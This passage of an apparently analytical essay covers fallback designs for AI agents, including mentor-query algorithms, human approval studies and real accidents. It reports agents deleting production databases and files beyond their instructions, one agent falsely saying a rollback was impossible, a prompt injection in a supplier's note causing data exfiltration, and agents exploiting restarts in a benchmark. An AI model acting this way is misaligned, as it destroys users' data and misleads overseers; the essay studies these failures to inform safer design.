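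The terms left out make this worse. The logarithm of a million is about 14, which would raise the first regret in the table from 0.01 to 0.14. The limit on questions also contains the largest distance between two situations, raised to the power n, the number of dimensions. If that distance is 2, the factor is 1,024 in ten dimensions, and the limit allows a question at every step.

The theorem guarantees very little for realistic inputs. Even a 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 dimensions, and the situation of an agent on a company's server includes files, messages and their histories. The theorem gives worst-case limits, so a real learner may do much better, and a description with only a few dimensions might satisfy local generalization. But to rely on the guarantee, a designer would have to find that description and show that it leaves out nothing that matters. Plaut and colleagues suggest in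 the follow-up that a set of examples collected in advance would reduce the need to cover the whole space with questions.

The guarantee also requires a recommender that learns from the mentor's answers, so it isn't a full fallback guarantee, which would hold even for an arbitrarily bad recommender. If a hostile recommender replaced the learned policy, the familiarity check would still limit each mistake to 0.0001 in one dimension, but nothing would limit the number of mistakes. A million of them could reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe to e^(−100).

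### From avoiding disaster to doing well

An agent that never causes a catastrophe may still achieve nothing, so the follow-up adds a reward. It also lets actions permanently change later situations, as in a Markov decision process with traps. It compares the agent with the mentor on the mentor's own path, so ending up in Hell counts as a failure.

Plaut and colleagues reach this harder problem by three reductions. Each turns an algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. They start with ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after every step and no mistake is permanent. The first reduction makes the learner ask for answers at random steps and ignore the other steps. If it asks at one step in 30, it makes up to about 30 times as many mistakes as it would have made on the answered steps alone. The second adds the check for familiarity, so that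 the remaining mistakes do little harm.

The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. The agent never observes the payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the limit on regret holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The proof uses payoffs that represent the probability of moving into certain states, which shows that the agent is about as likely as the mentor to be in any given set of states. If the regret in the catastrophe problem is at most R, the agent's total reward over T steps is at most (T + 1)R below the mentor's.

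Both the regret per step and the share of questions are now on the order of T^(−1/(2n+2)). Over a million steps, that is about 3% in one dimension and 53% in ten. The agent does better than this in Heaven or Hell because its first situation is always unfamiliar, so it asks the mentor and follows the mentor to Heaven.

Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. One reason is the size of its list of candidate policies. In the 2024 version, the list could contain about 10^28 policies with one dimension, a million steps and a VC dimension of 5.

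### Two earlier designs

Asking a mentor for help in order to avoid traps is an older idea, and earlier proofs relied on Bayesian reasoning instead of distances. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) considers a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the mentor behaves, all equally likely at first. From time to time the agent draws a hypothesis and follows the best policy for it. But it takes an action on its own only if the mentor might also take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise it delegates the step to the mentor and learns from what the mentor does. In Heaven or Hell, the mentor would use a different door under each of the two hypotheses, so the agent delegates.

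Kosoy requires the mentor never to enter a trap and to take the best action with at least some small probability in every state. A mentor that picks at random among 20 safe actions, including the best one, meets both requirements, and the agent can still become nearly optimal. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will do about as well as its mentor.

The limits on regret and delegation are low if the agent considers few hypotheses. For an agent that plans about 100 million steps ahead, they are around 0.01 regret per step and around 100 delegations in total, ignoring constants. But both limits grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With a thousand hypotheses, they are more than 30,000 times larger, which makes the limit on regret useless at this horizon. The agent also drops hypotheses that become very unlikely, and if it ever drops the true one, it may enter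 a trap.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) assumes much less about the world. Its agent considers an infinite list of models, which can include every computable one. In these models, what happens next may depend on the entire past. The agent adds models to a set, from most to least probable, until the set covers a fraction β of its belief, for example 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across the models in that set. If the mentor might do much better than this pessimistic estimate, the agent probably defers to the mentor.

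"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent never causes an event that has not happened before unless the mentor causes it first. For any such event, the agent's set of world-models contains one that matches the true world exactly until the event happens and gives zero reward forever after. No evidence can count against this model before the event, so a pessimistic agent continues to take it into account and avoids the event. The argument that asymptotically optimal agents must try everything is similar, except that there an untested plan might lead to maximal reward forever.

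The designer doesn't have to know what to forbid. If no one has ever deleted the last copy of the customer database, the agent probably won't do it, even though nobody wrote a rule about databases. But it avoids harmless novelties for the same reason. The required pessimism can also be extreme. The probability of causing the event is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true model and c is how plausible the disastrous version is in comparison. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a limit of 1% requires a β of 0.9999999.

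| | Prior knowledge | States | Mentor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, with the follow-up | A learnable class of policies that contains the mentor's | Infinitely many, with a distance between them | Any, but the agent is only about as safe as the mentor | Close to the mentor after a known number of steps |
| Kosoy | A finite list of equally likely hypotheses that contains the truth | Finitely many | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | Close to the optimum for a known planning horizon |
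| Cohen and Hutter | An infinite list of models that contains the truth | No restriction | Any policy on a second infinite list, but trusted not to cause the disaster | At least as good as the mentor eventually, with no date |

Each design makes weak assumptions in some respects but has limitations in others. Cohen and Hutter assume the least about the world, but their agent's beliefs can be computed only for very simple lists of models. Their comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current position, so only the theorem about new events protects the agent from traps. Kosoy's agent needs a short list of possible worlds, which someone has to write correctly. Plaut and colleagues' agent needs neither a list of worlds nor a prior, but it must reliably recognize unfamiliar situations.

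### Does the agent know when to ask?

Plaut and colleagues concede that their follow-up effectively requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which doesn't exist. Even if a detector misses only 1% of them, an agent that meets 10,000 unfamiliar situations will handle 100 without help.

Many detectors check a trained model's internal features and raise an alarm if these are unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that such methods make errors that no tuning can remove, because they test whether an input produces unusual features, not whether the input itself is unusual. If the model never learned a feature that separates the live database from the test copy, both will look equally familiar to the detector.

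*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) reports this problem in CoinRun, a video game in which agents often learn the wrong goal during training. Asking for help consistently improved the agent's performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had already made mistakes. The internal state apparently didn't represent the coin, so it couldn't be used to detect that the coin was in an unfamiliar place. Late help is still useful in a game, but it can't undo an irreversible action such as deleting a database.

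Language-model agents have similar trouble. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, gives coding agents tasks with missing or contradictory information that they discover only as they work. In one common failure, the agent was confident in a wrong belief and didn't notice that anything was missing. Training helped, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of task. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models differ widely in how sure they must be before they act without a human. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, two older models from the same family, had thresholds 38 percentage points apart. Upgrading a model can therefore unintentionally change how often an agent asks for help.

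### When nobody can answer

The proofs also assume that the situation doesn't change while the agent waits for the mentor's answer, which isn't true of a moving car. As runs get longer, the agent asks for help on a smaller share of steps, but the total number of questions rises. In one dimension, the 2024 algorithm asks about 100,000 questions in a million steps and about 32 million in a billion. At a minute per answer, the mentor would need about 200 working days for the shorter run and about 300 working years for the longer one.

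Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, reply with an agent that has no mentor but can abstain. At each step it either runs an existing policy, which can gain at most 1 but may lose any amount, or does nothing and gets 0. They assume that the policy does well in one completely familiar situation, and that its reward changes at a limited rate with distance from that situation. If the reward is 0.5 in the familiar situation and falls by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, then running the policy at a distance of 20 loses at most 1.5, which is small enough to risk as an experiment. At a distance of a million, it could lose almost 100,000, which is too much to risk.

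Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and only where its experience doesn't show that acting is harmful. If the situations come from a fixed distribution, its regret per step shrinks to zero. As with the mentor, the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Liaw and Plaut also prove that some caution is necessary but not always enough. If extreme situations are common enough, an agent that always acts at the first step can have infinite expected regret. And if every situation is far from the familiar one, no algorithm does well. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, all at a distance of 1,000 from the familiar one, and the policy earns either 1 everywhere or 1 minus the distance. The agent can't learn which by abstaining. If it tries the policy once, it may lose 999, and if it never does, it may miss a total gain of 1,000.

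Abstention is itself a fallback, and the proof assumes that it is always safe, which rules out uses such as driving.

### What people approve

In all the designs with a mentor, the mentor chooses the action. Most AI agents instead propose an action and ask a person to approve it, so the person has to judge an action rather than choose one. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who would never carry out a dangerous sequence of actions may still fail to recognise one. For example, an accountant would never assemble confidential records in twelve small steps and send them to an outsider, but might well approve the twelfth step if an agent proposed it.

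Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless.

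They had 80 volunteers decide on 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
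| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. The advantage of the last prompt over the log is less certain, since the plausible range runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, so an agent that keeps retrying would probably soon get one approved.

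These volunteers knew that their task was to judge requests. People who are trying to finish other work do worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

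The company ran this study to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, and the testers weren't risking their own files, so the true rate may be higher. But the decline within a session is hard to explain except by habit or fatigue. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding the testers' judgement would have raised this to only 89.6%, because they rejected six commands that the check allowed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

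Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission prompts. A careful reviewer might approve just as many, since most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. It is more informative that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Many of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that people engage when asked what the agent should do. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure.

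Some users remove the mentor altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's coding agent start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents that damaged files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without approval. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. The sample includes only cases of damage, so we can't use it to estimate how often review prevents damage.

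These findings contradict Plaut and colleagues' assumption that the mentor follows a fixed policy. Their agent can ask on 72% of steps and get the same quality of answer each time, but a human reviewer gets worse with every routine question. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions a day. If it asks for help on 1,000 actions, including all ten dangerous ones, and the reviewer catches 5% of those ten, the reviewer stops an average of 0.5 a day. If it asks on only 20, including eight of the ten, and the reviewer catches 17% of those eight, the reviewer stops about 1.4 a day. The second agent is safer even though it never asks about two of the dangerous actions.

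## What do real accidents show about fallbacks?

Every system in the following accidents had a fallback, such as a human supervisor, an emergency brake, an older version of the software or a backup. Some fallbacks acted too late and two made things worse, but several recovered data that the owner had thought was lost.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital, which handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on unintended trades it made in 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to a function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. The function was part of the firm's order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges.

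The function had a counter that made it stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test the function again. In July 2012, the firm installed new software that reused the function's flag, a setting on an order that switches the function on. A technician left one of the eight servers without the new software, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the flag reached that server and started the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer had its counter.

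The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades. By the end, Knight held $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares short. The average trade lost only about $115, so the stakes of each step were low. But the router made about 1,500 trades a second, and the correction took 45 minutes.

Knight had a warning before the first of these trades. From 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function and reported an error. Nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

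After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position build up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Nothing connected this limit to the router, so the orders continued. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic halt at that point would have reduced the loss to about $140,000, assuming Knight lost the same 7% of the positions' value. The firm already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one trading group. The router handled about 1% of US share trading, so a false alarm would have delayed customers' orders, but a few such delays would almost certainly have cost far less than $460 million.

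The staff's attempt at a rollback increased the damage. While they searched for the fault, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still had the old function, and incoming orders with the flag now activated it there too. The earlier version had been safe only as long as nobody sent it an order with the flag, but by August customers were sending such orders, and rolling back the servers couldn't change that.

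Knight had a milder accident ten months earlier, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that desk's system but, according to the SEC, didn't consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### A one-second delay in Tempe

Knight's correction was slow by accident, but a designer can also build in a delay on purpose. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

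The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It switched between classifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". After every switch, it ignored her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stand still or move along the next lane. The distances and braking rates in the table were calculated from the speeds in the report.

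| Time before impact | What the software did | Distance left | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle | 110 m | 1.8 m/s² |
| 2.6 seconds | Classified her as a bicycle that was standing still | 50 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 seconds | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the lane, and planned to steer around it | 28 m | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second | 22 m | 8.4 m/s² |
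| 0.2 seconds | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | 4 m | 46 m/s² |

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, although the police calculated that the car could brake at about 9 on that road. To stop in time, the car would have had to start braking about 1.5 seconds before the impact at the lower rate, or about 1.1 seconds before it at the higher rate. These times assume that the brakes reach full force immediately. Uber also limited how quickly the software could apply the brakes, which increases the time needed at the lower rate to about 2.2 seconds.

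Uber added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. The F-16's collision avoidance system also waits, but it is designed to act while its fallback can still work. Uber's delay began about 0.1 seconds before the last moment at which the car could have stopped, so it ended about 0.9 seconds too late.

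Even after the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. This rule treated a collision at 10 mph as no better than one at 39 mph, the speed at which the car hit the woman. Uber later changed the software to also brake to make a collision less severe.

The operator was the main fallback. The NTSB concludes that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching the road. But she looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up only one second before it. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show. She spent 34% of the time looking down while the car was moving on public roads. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked the recordings from the operator-facing camera.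 The software also did not alert her when the delay began, although the delay was partly meant to give her time to act.

The car had a third fallback, Volvo's own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with this braking switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably too favourable, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Volvo also specified pedestrian braking only up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling at 43 to 45 mph until the last second.

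Uber switched off the Volvo system, a working fallback, without fully replacing it. It did so because the system's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems. The conflict was solvable, since after the crash Uber made Volvo's braking available during automated driving.

### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

Cruise operated driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. According to the Department of Justice, the car didn't detect that she was underneath it. The car then tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet.

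Fortune (2024) reports that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and Cruise gives the same explanation. Pulling over is a sensible response to a side impact, because a car that stays in its lane may get hit from behind. Whether pulling over is safe depends on facts the monitor has to get right, most importantly, in this case, where the pedestrian was.

There was still time for a correction in this case, because the car could have prevented the second injury by staying where it was once it had stopped. The fallback failed the condition that it must lead to an acceptable outcome from the current state. A proof about a fallback usually starts from the true state, but a real wrapper chooses its fallback using an estimate of it. If the estimate is wrong, the wrapper may leave a safe state to carry out its safety manoeuvre.

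Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and updated the software so that they stay stationary in similar cases (Krisher, 2023). This would have prevented the dragging. But a car that never moves after a collision may block an ambulance or stand on a railway crossing, so the software still has to recognise which cases are similar, the kind of judgement it failed at in October. A safer rule would be to stay still whenever the car can't account for everyone who was near it, even though this will sometimes obstruct traffic.

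Cruise was also slow to correct the rest of its fleet. The recall documents appeared on 8 November, 37 days after the crash, and until then any other Cruise car in service could have made the same mistake. The company admitted sending the federal regulator a report that left out the dragging, which weakened the outside supervision that might have shortened the delay. California suspended the company's licence for driverless cars on 24 October, according to Luu's summary of the investigation that Cruise commissioned.

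### Data that wasn't lost

In the physical accidents, it was clear whether the harm could be reversed. With software agents, the owner may wrongly believe that a loss is permanent. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a coding platform. The agent deleted his production database, the live one with real data, even though he had declared a code freeze, an instruction not to change anything.

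Replit's fallback was a rollback function. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work in this situation. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the agent had said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that included database changes.

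The database was therefore recoverable throughout, but Lemkin had no reliable information about the fallback. Moldovan and Abbeel's point that a rover has to know its way home applies to the owner of a database too. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the database from scratch, or closed the account and lost the checkpoints as well.

An agent's description of the damage is thus poor evidence of whether the damage is reversible. In *Remediation*, the engineer Vanlightly discusses this case alongside a similar one involving Google's Gemini agent, and asks what should happen after an agent makes a mistake. One practical answer is for someone other than the agent to check what can be restored before anyone makes further changes.

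Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback and adding a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases is the most valuable change because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database with a single call to Railway, the company that hosted it. The deletion took nine seconds, according to PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

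The agent had been working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When its credentials didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway the command. The volume contained both the production database and the regular backups, so the command deleted both.

Several safeguards existed, but none prevented this call from deleting the data. The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to cancel a deletion, but deletions made through its programming interface took effect immediately. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but the rule it quoted against irreversible commands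 is informative. That rule named only Git commands, so it didn't literally cover deleting a volume at a hosting provider, which is far more serious than most of those commands.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that he created it to manage web addresses, and that Railway never warned him it could also delete volumes. He also says Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that tokens limited to one project or one environment existed, but this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the website didn't make the right choice obvious.

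Both accounts describe a token with far more power than its task required. Railway's narrower tokens limit which projects someone can change, but Crane also wanted to limit the kinds of change. A token limited to one project might still have been able to delete that project's database, so Crane's proposal would have given better protection here.

Their accounts of the recovery differ mainly because they wrote at different times. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could restore anything, and had gone back to a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the database from copies it keeps at another site in case a datacentre fails. According to Abdelwahab, the customer got all its data back.

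The deletion still did lasting harm. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payments, calendars and emails. The data was recoverable, but even a fully correct list of Saturday's customers was of little use by Monday, because people had needed it on Saturday morning.

The same command had a different official outcome for another customer. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a user asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replies that deletions through the programming interface are immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to such deletions. An agent that had read the documentation in early April would have correctly classed the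 command as irreversible, even though Railway had copies from which it could sometimes restore the data.

Even those copies don't cover every kind of deletion. In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a database without deleting its volume asked for the same kind of recovery and was told that the two scenarios were very different. A designer who relies on a provider's emergency copies therefore needs to know which accidents they are meant to cover.

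### Copies that the agent couldn't delete

In other cases from 2026, the data survived because a copy was outside the agent's reach. In February, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy his wife's desktop and delete temporary files. He said it had deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photos, according to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI systems. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* adds that the command bypassed the computer's Trash and that ordinary recovery tools failed. Apple's support staff helped him restore the photos from iCloud, the company's online storage.

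On 4 November, the law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber some pages, and Claude deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them from Dropbox, another storage service, which keeps earlier versions of files. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, attributes the recovery to Claude's lack of access to this version history.

The Trash folder is a fallback for people who delete files by clicking on them. An agent that uses text commands can bypass it unintentionally, just as the PocketOS agent bypassed the 48-hour window on Railway's website. Online storage isn't automatically safer, because a service that synchronises files usually copies deletions too. It helped Davidov and Baude because it also kept the deleted files for a while. That protection could also have failed if either agent had been logged in to the storage account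 with permission to erase old versions, so whether an agent's credentials can delete a copy matters more than where the copy is stored.

A copy is also useful only if it works. In October, reports appeared that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a Swedish reality show. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to the production server. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, blames human error and a failed backup. AI's role is therefore in doubt, but the backup did fail. The show needs a complete re-edit, and its premiere has moved to 2027.

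Since the producers can edit the show again, the raw footage presumably survived. The deletion was irreversible, but the producers could recover from it with months of work. The footage was a second fallback, although they probably never thought of it as one.

### Too fast to interrupt

In September 2026, Anthropic's coding agent allegedly deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The user had told the agent to change only a test copy of the project. Cross says the cause was a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to the contents of another. The agent misjudged where the test copy ended and deleted the real files.

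That is about 466 files a second. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers took a median of 16 seconds to judge a request from a short description. A user who noticed the deletion immediately but took 16 seconds to react would have lost about 7,500 files. At PocketOS, even an instant reaction would not have helped, because a single call carried out the whole deletion.

Requiring approval in advance might not have saved the 48,000 files either. If the agent had asked for permission to delete a folder inside the test copy, the request would have looked harmless. A monitor that compares the folder's name with a list of permitted folders could also allow the deletion. To catch the error, the monitor would have to follow the junction and check where the files are stored.

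An automatic limit on quantity is cruder but would have worked. A limit of 100 deletions would have stopped the agent in about a fifth of a second. Knight's $2 million limit could have worked the same way. Such limits are useful when a large loss consists of many small steps, because they don't require anyone to understand what has gone wrong, but they can't prevent a single call from deleting a production database.

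### How often does this happen?

These accidents show that certain failures are possible, but not how common they are. People report deletions that cause damage or shock, so the sample contains too few fallbacks that worked immediately. It may also overstate permanent losses, because the first reports on Replit and PocketOS appeared when the data still seemed to be gone.

The reported cases could also be biased the other way, making recovery look easier than it usually is. Davidov got help from Apple's support staff, and Crane's post was so widely read that Railway wrote its reply as if readers had already seen it. A customer without an audience may find recovery harder and is less likely to appear in the news. Four of the cases above involve Anthropic's models, but without knowing how much people use each company's agents, we can't conclude that Anthropic's are more destructive.

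The report on Tempe is unusual because it also covers trips on which nothing went wrong. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times. Across all its test locations, the company had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents with cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in none did the test car hit a pedestrian. This record is limited evidence of safety, because even after 50,000 independent trips without hitting a pedestrian, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 17,000 per trip, at the usual 95% confidence level.

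The best available estimate of how many irreversible actions AI agents take comes from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, in which about 8,000 of the sampled tool calls, or 0.8%, appeared to be irreversible. If irreversible calls occurred at random, an agent that makes 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one. But they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as answering customers' emails, so many agents will make none while others make a lot of them.

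This percentage is the share of calls that a model classified as irreversible, not the share that caused accidents. Some of the 8,000 calls may have had no real effect, because Anthropic couldn't distinguish live use from tests and simulations. For privacy reasons, the company also couldn't check the model's classifications by inspecting the underlying data by hand. If the model wrongly labelled even 0.5% of reversible calls as irreversible, those errors would make up more than half of the 0.8%.

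A classifier that sees only the call also has no information about what the provider does with it. The command that deleted PocketOS's database was officially permanent one week and reversible the next, after Railway added its 48-hour window, but it would look the same to the classifier in both weeks.

In the same study, about 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person. The true figures are probably lower, because Anthropic found that its model often labeled calls as involving a person when they didn't. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. If complex tasks also tend to give agents more access, people are less often involved when a mistake can do more damage.

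Tests by AI companies can fill part of the gap. The 89% success rate of Anthropic's automatic check measures how well one safeguard works once a dangerous command exists, but not how often agents produce such commands. A test also covers only the route its designers had in mind. According to Crane, Railway's chief executive responded to the deletion by saying "We have evals for this", referring to automated tests of how AI systems behave. Railway describes such tests for its own agent, which needs the user's approval for destructive operations, but Crane's agent came from another company and called the programming interface directly.

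An estimate of permanent losses would need at least three rates. Suppose an agent attempts a ruinous deletion once in a million calls, a check misses 11% of these attempts, and no usable copy survives in a tenth of the deletions that result. A billion calls would then produce 1,000 attempts, 110 deletions and 11 permanent losses. News reports might cover most of the 11 and some of the 110, but hardly any of the 890 attempts that the check blocked. Someone who knew only the news reports couldn't tell how well the check worked.

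Hosting companies are well placed to measure the missing rates. Railway now holds every deleted volume for 48 hours, so it could count how many deletions its customers cancel, how many of those came from AI agents, and how long the customers took to notice.

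## Can actions be made reversible, and when is it worth waiting?

Whether anyone can undo an action often depends on the systems around it, as with Railway's 48-hour window for deletions. Other designers have looked for more general ways to make irreversible actions correctable.

Suppose a shop has sold a faulty $40 kettle to 200 customers. An agent has to mark their orders as refunded, send the money through a payment provider and email them. The agent confuses two model numbers and does all of this for 200 people whose kettles work, at a cost of $8,000. The table shows what five methods could do about it.

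| Method | What it does for the shop | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Puts the order records back as they were before the agent started | It doesn't bring back the money or the emails |
| Transaction | Applies all 200 changes to the records together, or none of them | At the edge of the shop's own database |
| Compensating action | Asks the customers to return the money and emails a correction | When a customer refuses or has already acted on the first email |
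| Staged execution | Keeps the payments and emails in a queue until the list passes a check | Once the queue goes out, or if the agent needs a reply before it can continue |
| Delayed commitment | Sends everything a day later unless someone cancels | If nobody notices the error that day, or the customers need the message sooner |

### Restoring a saved state

Waghmare and Sufi tested snapshots on text files that someone else had changed after the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight tests. A second method, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's edit in the four tests where the two edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, both edits were on the same line, so the method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The shop has the same problem if new orders arrive before anyone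 notices the wrong refunds.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) builds snapshots into a design that treats the agent as completely untrusted. The agent runs in a process that can only propose actions, and a separate process checks each proposal, saves a snapshot of the affected file or record if the action is destructive, and then carries out the action. The agent has no direct access to the snapshots. The design blocked 98.9% of 280 simulated attacks, but this figure measures the checks before execution, not whether the snapshots could repair the damage from the three attacks that got through.

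*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan et al., 2025) extends transactions to agents that repair cloud services. Before each attempt, the system records the current state and its severity, a weighted sum of alerts, broken service agreements and lost capacity. The repair agent may then run up to 20 commands. If the severity is no higher at the end than at the start, the changes stay. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses them, starting with the last. For example, the system keeps an attempt that raises the severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, but undoes one that raises it from 15 to 24 and then to 30, which returns it to 15.

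By induction, the severity between attempts never exceeds its starting value, however bad the repair agent's plans are. This is a fallback guarantee, with undo as the fallback. It requires that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. The system therefore refuses or replaces commands it can't undo. For example, if the agent tries to delete a file, the system moves the file to a backup volume instead. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo is still difficult in practice, especially when an application has its own internal state or has interacted with outside systems.

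In a test with GPT-4o, the system, which undoes failed attempts before retrying, solved nine of 13 repair problems. A version that retried without undoing them solved three, and a version with only one attempt solved two. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but undoing plausibly helps, because a failed repair often leaves the service in a worse state and makes the next repair harder. The results on a second benchmark are less convincing because, in eight of its problems, the agent exploited the fact that the simulated faults disappeared after a restart. Restarting wouldn't fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

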